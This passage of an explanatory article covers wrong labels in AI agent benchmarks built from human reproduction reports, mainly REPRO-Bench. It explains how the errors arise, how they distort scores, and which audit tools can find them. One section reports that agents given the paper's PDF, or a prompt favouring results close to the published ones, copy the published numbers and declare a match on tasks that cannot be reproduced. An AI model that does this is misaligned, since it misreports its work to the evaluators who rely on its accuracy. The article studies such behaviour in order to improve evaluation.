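# Correcting wrong labels in AI agent benchmarks built from human reproduction reports

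## Benchmarks that take their answers from human reproduction reports

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task over many steps. It reads files, writes and runs code, looks at the output and chooses what to do next. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare such agents. Each task is called an *instance* and has a *label* (or ground truth), the answer that the benchmark counts as right. An agent's accuracy is the share of instances on which its answer matches the label.

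That measure is only as accurate as the labels. When a label is wrong, an agent loses points for judging the instance correctly and gains points for making the same mistake as the people who wrote the label. Such errors are called *label noise*. They are harder to catch than in an arithmetic test, where anyone can redo the sum, in the small group of benchmarks that test whether agents can judge if a published study is reproducible. These benchmarks take their labels from reports by people who tried to reproduce the study, so checking one label can mean reading the report, the study and the study's code. Correcting the labels involves finding the suspect ones, deciding what is wrong with each, choosing a remedy, and working out how far the old scores can still be trusted.

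### Reproduction and replication

The studies are mostly statistical analyses in economics and political science. *Reproducing* such a study computationally means running its original code on its original data and comparing the output with the reported results, while *replicating* it means applying the same methods to new data. *REPRO-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Soós and colleagues, 2026) both make this distinction, although everyday usage is looser.

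Suppose a paper reports that a training scheme raised wages by 6%. A reproducer runs the paper's original script and checks whether the output shows the 6%, while a replicator measures the effect again in another group of trainees. The replication can fail even if the original study was done correctly, since the new trainees may be different people in a different economy. A reproduction uses the same inputs and instructions, so it should give the same numbers. When it doesn't, the likely causes are a missing file, a newer version of the software, a random step without a fixed seed, a coding error, or a mistake in the paper.

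A paper's *reproduction package* is the data, code and documentation that its authors release. A *reproduction report* describes what happened when other people tried to reproduce the paper's results. These reports take a lot of labor to produce. The largest collection comes from the economist Abel Brodeur and colleagues, who in 2024 published a mass reproduction of 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals. Hu and colleagues note that it took 347 social scientists. The reproducers found coding errors in a quarter of the papers, even after setting aside trivial problems such as wrong file paths. An agent that could do the same work for a few dollars a paper would be useful, and the existing reports can be used to test one.

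Replication reports can also supply a benchmark's answers. Nguyen and colleagues built a benchmark of 39 instances from human replication studies in which the replicators had written down in advance what would count as success. The reports state whether the result met those criteria (it did in 20 cases and did not in 19), so the labels can be taken almost directly from them. Reproduction reports seldom give such a clear verdict, so benchmark builders have to turn a prose discussion into a single answer. This extra step is a large part of why labels from reproduction reports need auditing.

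### How REPRO-Bench chose its papers

REPRO-Bench, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2025, consists of 112 instances. Each is one published social science paper with its reproduction package and one label. Ninety-two of the papers come from the mass reproduction by Brodeur and colleagues. Many papers in that collection reproduced largely or fully, which would have made for a lopsided test, so the team added 20 papers with known problems from three other places:

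- Eleven come from the discussion papers of the Institute for Replication, a body that organises reproductions and replications. The team took reports from January to September 2024 that had found errors in the data or code.
- Seven come from the Retraction Watch database of withdrawn papers. These are social science papers from 2019 onwards that journals had retracted for errors in data, analysis, methods or results. The team left out any PDF with a "Retracted" watermark, which would have given the game away.
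- Two come from Twitter/X, where posts in the first half of 2024 had pointed out reproducibility problems. The reproduction report in these cases is the full write-up and code behind the link, and not the post itself.

Every paper also had to meet five general criteria. It had to be in social science and have a valid DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) and a publicly available reproduction package. It also needed a credible public reproduction report that was written by social science experts, examined the results thoroughly, and was influential and well regarded. Finally, the package's README file or the report had to state that the reproduction takes less than two hours, so that the benchmark would not take too long to run.

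Because of the 20 additions, the mix of labels in REPRO-Bench is partly a design choice and can't be used to estimate how often social science results reproduce.

### What the agent gets and what it must return

The agent starts in a directory that contains a PDF of the paper and a folder with the reproduction package. It does not get the reproduction report. Its instructions list the paper's "major findings", which are the tables, figures and stated results that it should check. Each entry is a *reproduction item*. The agent can run any command and install any software it needs, and Stata, MATLAB and other programs are already installed.

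At the end, the agent must write a single whole number from 1 to 4 to a file with a prescribed name and location. The answer is correct only if it equals the label, so if the label is 4, an answer of 3 scores zero, just as an answer of 1 does.

Producing that one number can require going through a lot of material. The average package contains 142 files and takes up 4.2 gigabytes, and the average paper is 29 pages long. Sixty-three packages use only Stata (a commercial statistics program), 25 use only R, and 15 mix several languages. Hu and colleagues found practically no correlation between the labels and features such as the length of the paper, the size of the package or the number of items, so an agent can't do well by relying on such features.

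### The four scores

Hu and colleagues defined the scale themselves, following the standards of the mass reproduction. They did not use the Social Science Reproduction Platform's ten-level scale because its first eight levels mostly record whether data and code are available.

| Score | Definition | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "major findings are irreproducible" | 20 |
| 2 | "minor inconsistencies and/or errors in the provided code" | 36 |
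| 3 | "minor issues at the display and reporting level, e.g., rounding errors" | 8 |
| 4 | "major findings are fully reproducible" | 48 |

Scores 1 and 2 together cover 56 papers, and so do scores 3 and 4.

Hu and colleagues give an example of each of the two middle scores. The example of a 2 is a study of public opinion on the treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its reproducers found no major coding errors, but they noticed that the code treated missing values of the gender variable inconsistently. This affects the structure of the data but not the core findings. The example of a 3 is a study of social class and unethical behaviour that reports a figure of 3.9. The reproducers computed 3.848456, which rounds to 3.8. They suggest that the authors first rounded it to 3.85 and then to 3.9.

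In both examples the findings reproduce, but a 2 has a flaw in the code and a 3 has one in the write-up. The scale therefore measures more than how closely the reproduced numbers match the printed ones. A paper whose tables all reproduce exactly can still be a 2 if someone reading the scripts found a small error in them. An agent that only runs the code and compares numbers cannot tell such a paper from a 4.

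### From report to label

For each instance the team had to extract two things from the reproduction report: the list of items and the score.

Each instance lists the items that the reproducers reproduced. For example, the reproducers of a study of land reform in El Salvador redid the original paper's Table 5 and Figure 6, so that instance lists "Table 5" and "Figure 6". Where reproducers had checked a result that appears only in the running text, the team copied the sentence word for word from the paper. The lists range from one item to 19, with an average of five. Each instance gets one score, however many items it covers.

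The procedure was the same for both. The lead author read the report and wrote down the items and the score. The rest of the five-person team, including a legal expert who knew the structure and language of social science documents well, then checked them, and the team discussed each case until everyone agreed.

Hu and colleagues regard this as an objective task because, they argue, reproductions in social science follow a standard procedure, so each outcome falls deterministically into one of the four scores. This seems too strong. Unanimity after discussion shows that five people could accept a label, but not that each would have chosen it working alone from the report. Because the checkers began with the lead author's proposal, the procedure also yields no rate of disagreement from which to estimate the number of errors.

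The procedure also relies entirely on the report. As the team describes it, nobody had to run a package to confirm a label, unlike in CORE-Bench, an earlier benchmark whose makers reproduced the papers themselves. This was a reasonable way to save work with 112 packages in half a dozen languages. But it means that REPRO-Bench inherits any errors in the reports, and that its labels depend on what each report set out to check.

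### First results

Hu and colleagues tested three existing agents in 2025, all running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024. The best was CORE-Agent, designed for CORE-Bench, which matched 21.4% of the labels. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, matched 20.5%. SWE-Agent, built for fixing software, matched 1.8%, or 10.7% when answer files it saved in the wrong folder are also counted.

These results are poor, since guessing at random among four scores would give 25%. Part of the problem was that CORE-Agent produced a valid answer file on only 46.4% of instances. Of the answers it did give, a little under half were right.

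The team then built REPRO-Agent by adding instructions to CORE-Agent. The instructions laid out a workflow, described common pitfalls (for example, Stata writes error messages to log files instead of the screen), and required the agent to save a dummy score before doing anything else. REPRO-Agent gave a valid answer on 92.9% of instances and reached 36.6% accuracy.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *PaperRepro*, raised the figure to 44.6%, still with GPT-4o, by dividing the work among several specialised agents. They ran each instance twice and counted it as correct if either run matched the label, keeping the first run's answer if both were wrong. The earlier agents appear to have had one attempt each.

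Always answering 4 is a better baseline for these scores than random guessing. It would score 42.9%, because 48 of the 112 labels are 4s. REPRO-Agent scores below this baseline, and PaperRepro beats it by two instances. The agents were not given the label distribution, though, and PaperRepro correctly identified 85% of the papers labelled 1, all of which the constant answer would miss. It identified only 14% of the papers labelled 2.

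These scores are now mainly of historical interest. Results for newer models that run REPRO-Bench's packages are hard to find, and the nearest evidence comes from other tests. Riehl (2026), in *ARA*, reports 61% accuracy for a system across three benchmarks of reproducibility assessment. That system assesses from the paper whether a reader could reconstruct the workflow; it does not run the code.

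*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) presents a new benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, and got every task right for 78.0% of the papers. For OpenAI's Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, the figures were 62.1% and 35.8%.

These figures can't be applied directly to REPRO-Bench. Apart from ten tasks that lacked the necessary data or code, Alizadeh and colleagues kept only results that came out identically in three manual runs, and they asked agents for the result rather than a verdict on the paper. They also found that adding the paper's PDF to the package lowered Claude Code's accuracy on the ten impossible tasks from 100% to 63.3%, apparently because it could copy the published number. REPRO-Bench has to supply the PDF for every task because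 agents must compare the output with the paper.

When the 2025 agents wrongly declared a fully reproducible paper irreproducible, the most common cause was that they could not find a file in the package. Claude Code dealt with missing software and broken file paths in every case that Alizadeh and colleagues gave it. Current agents would very likely score well above 44.6% on REPRO-Bench. If so, the labels matter more than they did in 2025. Each instance is worth 0.9 percentage points. A handful of wrong labels makes little difference to the score of an agent that misses 70 or 80 instances, but could account for a large share of the apparent mistakes of an agent that misses 15.

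### Kinds of correction

Zhang and colleagues audited the labels and released a corrected version under the name REPRO-Bench-S. They made three kinds of correction:

- *Item removal* deletes a table, figure or stated result from an instance's list because nothing in the reproduction package supports it.
- *Scope alignment* changes a label so that it describes only the listed items, in cases where the problems in the reproduction report concern other results.
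- *Relabelling*, which Zhang and colleagues call label correction, replaces a label that contradicts the evidence in the report and the package.

Two related operations do not change the labels. *Regrading* accepts an answer that the scoring program wrongly rejected, such as a correct number in an unexpected format. *Rescoring* compares the agent's stored answers with the corrected labels, without running the agent again.

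Item removal leaves the task in the benchmark but gives the agent one thing fewer to check. *Instance removal* deletes the entire task, including its paper and label. The two are easy to confuse because people who write about tests often use "item" for a whole question. If an instance lists five tables and the package has no code for one of them, item removal leaves an instance with four tables, which still counts as much as any other toward accuracy. Zhang and colleagues removed items from six instances but deleted no instances, so REPRO-Bench-S still has 112.

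## How a reproduction report becomes a wrong label

A REPRO-Bench label depends on three groups: the authors who released the package, the reproducers who tested it and wrote the report, and the benchmark team that turned the report into a list of items and a score. A mistake by any of them can make the label wrong. The label can also be wrong when nobody made a mistake, because the agent is asked a different question from the one the reproducers answered.

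### What the reports contain

Most of the reports come from the mass reproduction in *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, *Nature*, April 2026). Of its 110 reports, 83 began at "replication games", one-day events where small teams each choose a paper from a shortlist of about five. Most teams kept working afterwards. They spent an average of 13 days on a paper (standard deviation 24 days), and their reports averaged 19 pages.

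Besides running the original code, the teams tested robustness, meaning whether a result survives reasonable changes to the analysis, such as different control variables or a different sample. All but seven of the reports contain robustness checks. Of the estimates that were originally statistically significant, 72% stayed significant and kept their direction. Each team chose which claims to examine and scored reproducibility only for those.

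The reproduction teams did not write their reports to serve as answer keys. A typical report discusses robustness at length, which REPRO-Bench does not cover, and may omit half of the paper's tables.

### Errors in the list of items

Some wrong instances stem from an item that the package cannot produce. The benchmark team copied its items from the reports, and a report can cover a table for which the package has no code. Some teams in the mass reproduction wrote their own code and worked from raw data they had downloaded themselves. Zhang and colleagues found listed items that they could not link to any script, intermediate file or derivable output. An agent that meets such an item must decide whether to mark the paper down for it or ignore it, and either choice can produce an answer that doesn't match the label. Differences in numbering may also cause errors. In the report on land reform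 in El Salvador, the paper's Table 5 appears as Table 1 and its Figure 6 as Figure 1, so the annotator has to match them up.

A label can also be wrong because the reproducers' complaint concerns a result that the benchmark doesn't list. Suppose the benchmark lists only Table 2, and the reproducers reproduce it exactly but also notice a small coding error that affects only an appendix table. If the annotator scores the report as a whole, the label is 2, but the right answer to the question the agent received is 4. The label is wrong for the task even though the reproducers were right and the annotator understood them.

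### Errors in reading the report

Annotators can also misread a report. Zhang and colleagues found scores that conflicted with the evidence in the report and the package, but they don't explain how each one came about.

Confusing robustness with reproducibility seems a likely cause of wrong labels. The terms are easy to confuse because even the mass reproduction defines reproducibility in two ways. Brodeur and his co-authors first call a claim computationally reproducible if the original data and protocols give the same results, but when describing their database of re-analyses, they define reproducibility as getting a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. A paper can meet the first definition but not the second. An annotator who reads that a result "did not hold" after the reproducers dropped a control variable might give the paper a 1, even though its code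 reproduces every published number.

Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues also turned these reports into data for their own analysis. To guard against this kind of error, they checked the entries internally, then sent each team of reproducers its own part of the database and asked the team to confirm it. Hu and colleagues describe checks within their own group but don't mention asking the reproducers. Asking the people who wrote a report whether its label is right takes little effort, and it should still be possible for recent reports.

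### Packages that differ from what the reproducers used

A label can be wrong because the package lacks data that the reproducers had. About 40% of the teams in the mass reproduction said that they or the Institute for Replication had contacted the original authors, or tried to. Seventeen percent could not access the authors' data, and another 17% needed help to reproduce the results. Authors sometimes supplied the data or explained how to get it. The reproducers can then correctly report that the results reproduce, even though an agent with only the public package lacks the data to run the analysis. Zhang and colleagues confirm that some papers in REPRO-Bench were marked reproducible despite missing data or dependencies.

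The package may also have changed since the report. Authors can add a file or fix a bug, and the provider of a dataset that a script downloads can revise or withdraw it. Zhang and colleagues don't list this among their corrections, so REPRO-Bench has no documented case of it, but one would be easy to miss. Unless the reproducers stated in the report which version they used, an auditor can't tell whether a label was always wrong or was right until the package changed.

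Unchanged files can produce different results. One team in the mass reproduction ran the original analysis in a different version of the same statistics program and got estimates that differed noticeably in size and significance.

### Errors and disputes in the report itself

The last possibility is that the reproducers were wrong. The Institute for Replication guards against this by sending each report to the original authors before release, and the reproducers may revise it after reading the reply. About 95% of the contacted authors responded. Of those, 59% gave informal feedback, 30% wrote a formal response, and 11% sent a brief note or said they could not respond.

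After this exchange, authors and reproducers still disagreed about 23% of the papers. Among papers with a formal response, the figure was over 75%, as expected, since satisfied authors have little reason to write one. Most disputes were about whether the robustness checks were valid, and these disputes should not affect a REPRO-Bench score. No dispute remained about whether a coding error existed, though authors and reproducers sometimes disagreed about how important an error was.

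That pattern gives us reason to trust the facts in the reports, but less reason to trust their judgements of severity. The figures are aggregates, so they don't show which REPRO-Bench labels depend on a disputed judgement.

### The score scale as a source of error

The severity of an error determines whether a paper gets a 1 or a 2. The mass reproduction found coding errors, including large numbers of duplicated observations, wrongly coded treatment variables and faulty control variables, but not all of them changed the paper's conclusions. Someone has to decide how far an estimate must move before the finding is no longer the same, because REPRO-Bench's definitions give no threshold.

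The definitions also overlap. A paper that reproduces fully despite a coding error fits both scores 2 and 4. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues also found transcription problems, mostly small numerical differences or rounding errors, in 13 papers. A paper with both a rounding error and a minor coding error fits scores 2 and 3. Presumably the lower score applies, but the published definitions don't include this rule.

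They also don't include a rule for combining items, so it is unclear whether the major findings are irreproducible if four tables reproduce and the fifth does not. The choice of rule can change how many papers count as reproducible. On the Social Science Reproduction Platform, a website for recording reproductions, volunteers, many of them students, score each table or figure separately from 1 to 10. Brodeur, Sung and colleagues (2025) combined these scores in two ways in *Assessing Reproducibility in Economics Using Standardized Crowd-sourced Analysis*. When they used each paper's best score, 38% of economics papers counted as reproducible, compared with 30% when they used its worst. The figures were 84% and 69% when they left out attempts that volunteers had abandoned for lack of materials.

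It can also be unclear which code errors should count toward the score. REPRO-Bench defines a score of 2 by errors "in the provided code", which most naturally means the whole package, but the agent's instructions list only a handful of items to check. An error in a script that cleans the data for the whole study may affect all of these items, while an error in a script that draws one appendix figure may affect none. An agent and an annotator can both notice the appendix error and still score it differently. The agent gives a 4 because the listed items are unaffected, and the annotator gives a 2 because the package contains an error.

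Finally, a 4 often means only that the reproducers reported no error. Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues think they undercounted coding errors, since reproducers may have missed some and many packages lack the raw data or the code that cleaned it. Six groups of analysts independently examined the database, and their clearest finding was that more experienced reproducers found lower rates of robustness. If more experienced reproducers also find more bugs, some 4s should be 2s, and an agent that reads the scripts more carefully than the reproducers did will lose points.

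### Do the reports determine the scores?

Hu and colleagues claim that the scores follow deterministically. This is true only if different reproducers of the same paper reach equivalent findings and different readers of the same report choose the same score.

The Social Science Reproduction Platform can be used to test the first condition, because 37 of its 330 economics papers have more than one reproduction. Brodeur, Sung and colleagues report that the gap between the highest and lowest scores for each of these papers averaged 2.92 points out of 10, and was two points or less for 49% of them. Scores varied partly because reproducers chose different tables, figures or claims.

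This result does not translate directly into an error rate for REPRO-Bench. On the platform's scale, the step from 4 to 5 separates code that fails from code that works, but a paper's score can rise from 5 to 10 without the paper becoming any more reproducible from its analysis data. Still, the result suggests that reproducers don't share a standard procedure that leads them all to the same conclusion. Brodeur, Sung and colleagues built the platform partly because no such procedure existed. They note that one person may spend a few hours on a paper's main results, while another spends several days on the whole paper.

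Nobody has measured the second condition for REPRO-Bench. To do so, two people would have to score the same reports independently and count how often they agree. I suspect agreement is high for papers where everything ran and nobody found a fault, and much lower for papers scored 2 or 3.

### How far human reproducers agree

The best evidence on mistakes by reproducers comes from an experiment in which many teams reproduced one study. *The reliability of replications* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2025) used a 2014 paper on whether immigration undermines public support for social policy. Two of the organisers had already reproduced the 2014 results independently, in different statistics programs, so they knew the right answer.

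Volunteer teams of one to three researchers were randomly assigned to two groups. One group got the paper, its technical appendix and the original code. The other got an anonymised description of the methods and the direction and significance of the results, without code or numbers. Both groups used the same survey data. Eighty-five teams finished, 39 with the code and 46 without, and together they reported 3,695 estimates.

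| Outcome | With code | Without code |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates with the same direction and significance as the original | 95.7% | 89.3% |
| Estimates within 1% of the original | 76.9% | 48.1% |
| Teams with at least 95% of their estimates within 1% | 61.5% | 6.5% |

Reproducers who have the code nearly always get the direction right, but often miss the exact number. Breznau and colleagues read each team's code to find out why. They counted 29 plain mistakes in 24 teams, such as copying a block of code and forgetting to change the variable name, swapping the two survey years, or pasting the wrong results into the answer sheet. Differences in procedure were more common than mistakes. Some teams classed people who help in a family business as outside the labour force, while the original study counted them as part-time workers.

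Breznau and colleagues also calculated how many reproductions are needed to be confident of the answer. Across both groups, 92.5% of estimates had the right direction and significance. If this is the chance *p* that a single reproduction is correct, then relying on one report per paper, as REPRO-Bench does, falls short of 95% confidence. With three independent reproductions, the chance that at least two are correct is *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), or 98.4%.

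The experiment probably overstates how often REPRO-Bench's reproducers got the numbers wrong. Even the teams with the original code had to write their own version, whereas a reproducer with a working package can just run the code. Recoding tends to produce differences. In the mass reproduction, 23 recoding exercises led to major differences for three papers and minor ones for ten. However, Breznau and colleagues did not ask anyone to judge whether a coding error was serious, a judgement that REPRO-Bench's middle scores require.

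### What random label noise does to a score

A simple model gives a rough estimate of the effect of wrong labels. Let *A* be the agent's true accuracy, the share of instances it judges correctly, and let *e* be the share of labels that are wrong. Assume the wrong labels fall at random, so the agent is as accurate on those instances as on the rest.

The agent can then earn a point in two ways. It can give the right answer where the label is also right, which happens on a share *A*(1 − *e*) of instances. Or it can give a wrong answer where the label is wrong too, and happen to match it. If *q* is the chance of such a match, this adds (1 − *A*)*eq*. So:

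observed accuracy = *A*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *A*)*eq*

For a perfect agent, *A* is 1 and the second term disappears, leaving 1 − *e*. Zhang and colleagues changed seven of REPRO-Bench's 112 labels. If those were the only wrong labels, *e* is 6.25% and a perfect agent would score 93.75%, or 105 out of 112.

Wrong labels reduce measured accuracy less for weaker agents. With four possible scores, *q* is 1/3 if the agent's errors are spread evenly across the three wrong scores and are independent of the annotator's. An agent with a true accuracy of 80% would then have a measured accuracy of 75.4%, and one at 50% would have 47.9%. At 25%, the level of random guessing, wrong labels make no difference on average.

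Random noise also narrows the gap between two agents, multiplying it by 1 − *e* − *eq*, or about 0.92 here, so a true lead of 10 points shows up as 9.2. The better agent should still score higher on average, but with 112 instances chance can easily reverse a small lead.

### Why real errors are not random

Most of the wrong labels in REPRO-Bench were scores of 2. Hu and colleagues assigned 36 scores of 2, and the corrected version has 30. Since the audit changed only seven labels, six of them must have been 2s. That is one in six of all the 2s, compared with one in 76 of the other labels. If seven errors had fallen at random among the 112 instances, the chance of six or more landing on 2s would be about 0.4%. PaperRepro disagreed with most of the 2s, so some of the concentration may come from the search itself, if those disagreements helped direct attention to particular instances. But one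 would also expect more errors in a score that depends on judgements of severity and scope.

The agent's mistakes may also be related to the annotator's. For example, a paper whose package lacks the data may have a label of 4 because the reproducers got the data from the authors. A careful agent that reports it cannot reproduce the results loses the point, while an agent that copies the published numbers from the PDF and declares a match gets it. On such instances *q* could be close to 1.

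Agents do behave this way. Alizadeh and colleagues tested the effect of adding the PDF, and also tried a prompt that tells the agent to explore defensible alternatives and choose the results closest to the published ones. With that prompt, accuracy on the ten impossible tasks was 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. Both had scored 100% with the ordinary prompt and no PDF.

A more general formula drops the assumption of randomness. Let *a* be the share of mislabelled instances that the agent judges correctly, and *m* the share on which it matches the wrong label. Then:

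observed accuracy = *A* − *e*(*a* − *m*)

The score can be off by as much as *e* in either direction, depending on the agent. Suppose that seven labels wrongly say "reproducible" and that two agents each get 90 of the other 105 instances right. The first agent notices the missing data in all seven cases, so its true accuracy is 97 out of 112, or 86.6%. The second copies the published numbers in all seven, so its true accuracy is 90 out of 112, or 80.4%. The benchmark would score the first agent at 80.4% and the second at 86.6%, putting the worse agent ahead by about six points.

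## Finding suspect labels

Properly checking one REPRO-Bench label takes a lot of reading, so auditors look for easier ways to choose which labels to check. In rough order of effort, they can run automatic checks, have a language model compare the parts of each task, read through agents' failures, or review every instance.

The methods also differ in which errors they can find. A search that starts from an agent's failures finds the wrong labels that lowered the agent's score but misses the ones that raised it. Correcting only the errors found this way can make the score less accurate.

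### Automatic checks

A program can catch faults that take no judgement to detect. For REPRO-Bench, it could confirm that each listed table or figure exists in the paper, that some script in the package produces it, and that the package contains the data the script loads. Reviewers working with Zhang and colleagues looked for these links manually, but a program could do much of this by searching the code for table names and tracing which files each script reads and writes.

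Such a program would raise false alarms. In one package that Zhang and colleagues describe, an analysis script loads a dataset called appendedfinal.dta, which another script has to create first. Other scripts load data from a folder on the authors' computer, so the path is broken even if the file is in the package. Some display a figure without saving it. A failed check is therefore a reason to look at the instance, not proof that anything is missing. Passing is weak evidence too, since a script can exist and still print the wrong numbers.

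Another low-effort method from machine learning is to train a classifier on the dataset and flag the labels it predicts poorly. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compared many versions of this method on image and tabular data. None was best in every case, but one combination was consistently near the top. The method suits REPRO-Bench poorly because a classifier would have only 112 examples to learn from, each a whole paper and package, and Hu and colleagues found that simple features of the papers do not predict the labels.

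### Comparing the parts of a task with a language model

Many faults only show up when someone compares two parts of a task. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, present BenchGuard, a tool that has a language model do this. For each task, the model receives the instruction, the reference program that produces the official answer, the scoring script and a description of the software environment. Its prompt sets out six phases:

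1. Read the instruction and work out what output it asks for.
2. Go through the reference program and check its method, data and output format.
3. Check that the scoring script measures what the instruction asks and accepts every valid answer.
4. Look for missing requirements, contradictions and impossible demands in the instruction.
5. Look for missing software, wrong file paths and similar problems in the environment.
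6. Merge duplicates and write the final list of findings.

All of this happens in a single model call, and ordinary code runs some simple checks alongside it. In the last phase, the model merges two findings if one fix would resolve both, and splits a finding if part of it could be fixed while the rest remained. For each finding, the model cites evidence and assigns a severity and a confidence level. Tu and colleagues warn that these levels are not calibrated and that an expert still has to judge each finding.

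The first audit with BenchGuard covered ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that its creators and nine subject experts had already reviewed in several rounds. The audit found 12 defects that the benchmark's creators then confirmed. In one task, the instruction named one data file while the reference program read another. In another, the instruction specified drugs as SMILES strings (a text notation for molecules), but the scoring script checked for drug names such as Foscarnet, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail.

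Individual models found between 7 and 10 of these 12 defects when they had only the task materials. These counts don't measure what share of all defects the models find, because the list of 12 came from the audit itself.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, is a more independent test. Experts had separately reviewed 50 of its tasks and revised 17, and Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 distinct issues. Five models together found 20 of the 24 (83.3%). The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 13 (54.2%), and only 11 issues were found by three or more models. Gemini 3.0 Flash, one of the five, also judged whether each finding matched an expert's issue. With two others of the five as judges instead, the total was 19 for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

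Running all five models on the 50 tasks cost $14.38 and took under 12 minutes. The models produced 383 findings, of which 272 matched none of the experts' issues. Tu and colleagues reviewed these by hand in less than an hour. Most concerned defensible scientific choices, scoring that did no demonstrated harm, or supposedly missing information that the agent already had. But 24 of the 272 pointed to five apparent contradictions that the experts had missed. One reference program silently dropped two samples that the instruction never mentioned, and all five models flagged it.

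These results are encouraging for REPRO-Bench, but most of the faults were of a different kind. Of the 24 expert issues, 21 were unclear or incomplete instructions and only three were errors in the reference answer. REPRO-Bench also has no reference program to check, so a model would have to compare the list of items, the reproduction report, the package and the label. For example, it could list every problem in the report and the item each one affects, which should expose labels that depend on an unlisted result. Tu and colleagues did not test this method.

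### Auto Benchmark Audit

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea on a much larger scale. Its tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, uses agents instead of a single model call. One agent downloads the benchmark and records where each task's files are. Another, running on Claude Opus 4.7, then opens a task's files and looks for faults in the instruction, the environment and the scoring.

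The auditing agent judges severity by estimating how five experienced developers in the relevant field would do if given the instruction. If most of them could produce an accepted answer, there is no fault, however hard the work is. A minor fault is a gap that a competent developer could fill with some effort. A major fault is one that expertise can't overcome, such as missing information or a test that doesn't match the instruction.

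Wang and colleagues ran the tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, and it flagged a major fault in 25.7% of them. The rate ranged from 13.2% for mathematics benchmarks to 42.2% for those on safety and alignment. REPRO-Bench was not among the 168.

They checked the findings in several ways:

| Check | Exact matches | Including partial matches |
|---|---|---|
| 56 major findings from 12 prominent benchmarks, reviewed by hand | 73% correct | 91% correct |
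| 25 major findings from SWE-bench Verified, reviewed by hand | 92% correct | 96% correct |
| 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 fixed independently | 14 found | 17 found |

The manual reviews measure precision, the share of the tool's findings that are right. The comparison with the maintainers' fixes measures recall, the share of real faults that the tool finds. The maintainers' list is more convincing because they compiled it without seeing the tool's output and had their own reasons for fixing those tasks.

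The 25.7% is the share of tasks flagged, and the true rate of major faults could be higher or lower. Some flagged tasks are fine, since the tool's precision is 73%, but the audit also missed faults. The figure comes from the tool's static mode, in which it reads only the task's files. On eight benchmarks, Wang and colleagues also let it read records of agents attempting the tasks. Static mode had flagged only about half of the major faults that this second audit found.

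A static audit cost about $0.60 per task, so auditing all 112 REPRO-Bench instances at that price would cost about $67. The actual cost would probably be higher, because a typical instance has far more material than most of the audited tasks, but it would still be much less than the cost of human review.

### Reading agents' failures

Disagreements between an agent's answer and the label are a natural place to look for bad labels, because at least one of the two is wrong and the agent's log often shows which. A corrected version of ELT-Bench, a data-engineering benchmark, was based on a review of failures only. Log analysis has also exposed faults in CORE-Bench.

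The search for suspect labels in REPRO-Bench began by accident, when Zhang and colleagues looked into why their agent, PaperRepro, so often gave a 1 to papers labeled 2, 3 or 4. There were 32 such cases. In 14 the agent failed to set up the software, and in 7 it chose the wrong script or ran scripts in the wrong order. In 6 it ran the code but did not save the output or could not match it to the listed items. Two more involved failed repairs, and one timed out. The remaining two looked like errors in the benchmark, because the packages lacked data or dependencies that the analysis needed.

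Those two cases prompted the audit of all 112 instances, which found faults in 13. Seven had wrong labels and six had unsupported items.

Reading the 32 cases turned up so few of these partly because those cases were only about half of the agent's disagreements with the labels. PaperRepro matched 50 labels and disagreed with 62. The other 30 disagreements include papers where it confused a 2 with a 4, and nobody has published a breakdown of the 30.

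An agent can also fail on an instance whose label is wrong. Suppose a paper has a label of 2 but deserves a 4, and the agent gives it a 1 because it could not install a package. The failed installation accounts for the disagreement, so someone reading the log is likely to record a setup failure without checking the label. The log would not reveal the labeling error, because the evidence for it is in the reproduction report. The counts before and after the audit imply that at least three of the seven corrected labels were raised from a 2.

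How much a reader can learn from a log also depends on what it contains. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. The agents in these runs operated websites and desktop software. They found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In 16 runs the agent had done the task and the scoring program rejected it, and in 7 the task itself was broken. Two language models first labelled the runs. Without screenshots, one model identified 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other identified 6 instead of 10. For REPRO-Bench, the equivalent would be a log that omits the tables and figures the agent produced.

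### Reviewing every instance

A full review is the only method that doesn't need a script, a model or an agent's answer to flag a label first. It is feasible for a benchmark of 112 instances. Zhang and colleagues compared the instances with the public reports and packages. Three of the authors, each with at least seven years of programming experience, independently reviewed the candidate problems. Zhang and colleagues don't explain how an instance became a candidate, so it is unclear whether all three read every report or only those that someone had already questioned.

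Experts can review every task and still miss errors. Those who reviewed 50 BIXBench tasks missed the two dropped samples that all five models detected. A larger example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates to filter out unfair ones, but a later audit found dozens of unfair tasks among the 500, as OpenAI reported in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

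### Why correcting only disagreements inflates the score

A *disagreement-only audit* checks only the labels that an agent's answers contradicted. It is an efficient way to find every wrong label that made the agent lose a point, but it misses wrong labels that matched the agent's answers and gave it points it should not have received.

Take a benchmark of 1,000 yes/no items, 10% of which have the wrong label. The agent's true accuracy is 60%, and it is as accurate on the mislabelled items as on the rest. The items then divide as follows:

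| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agent right | 540 (agree) | 60 (disagree) |
| Agent wrong | 360 (disagree) | 40 (agree) |

Because there are only two possible answers, an agent that is wrong on a mislabelled item always matches the label. The benchmark therefore counts 540 + 40 = 580 answers as correct, and the original score is 58%.

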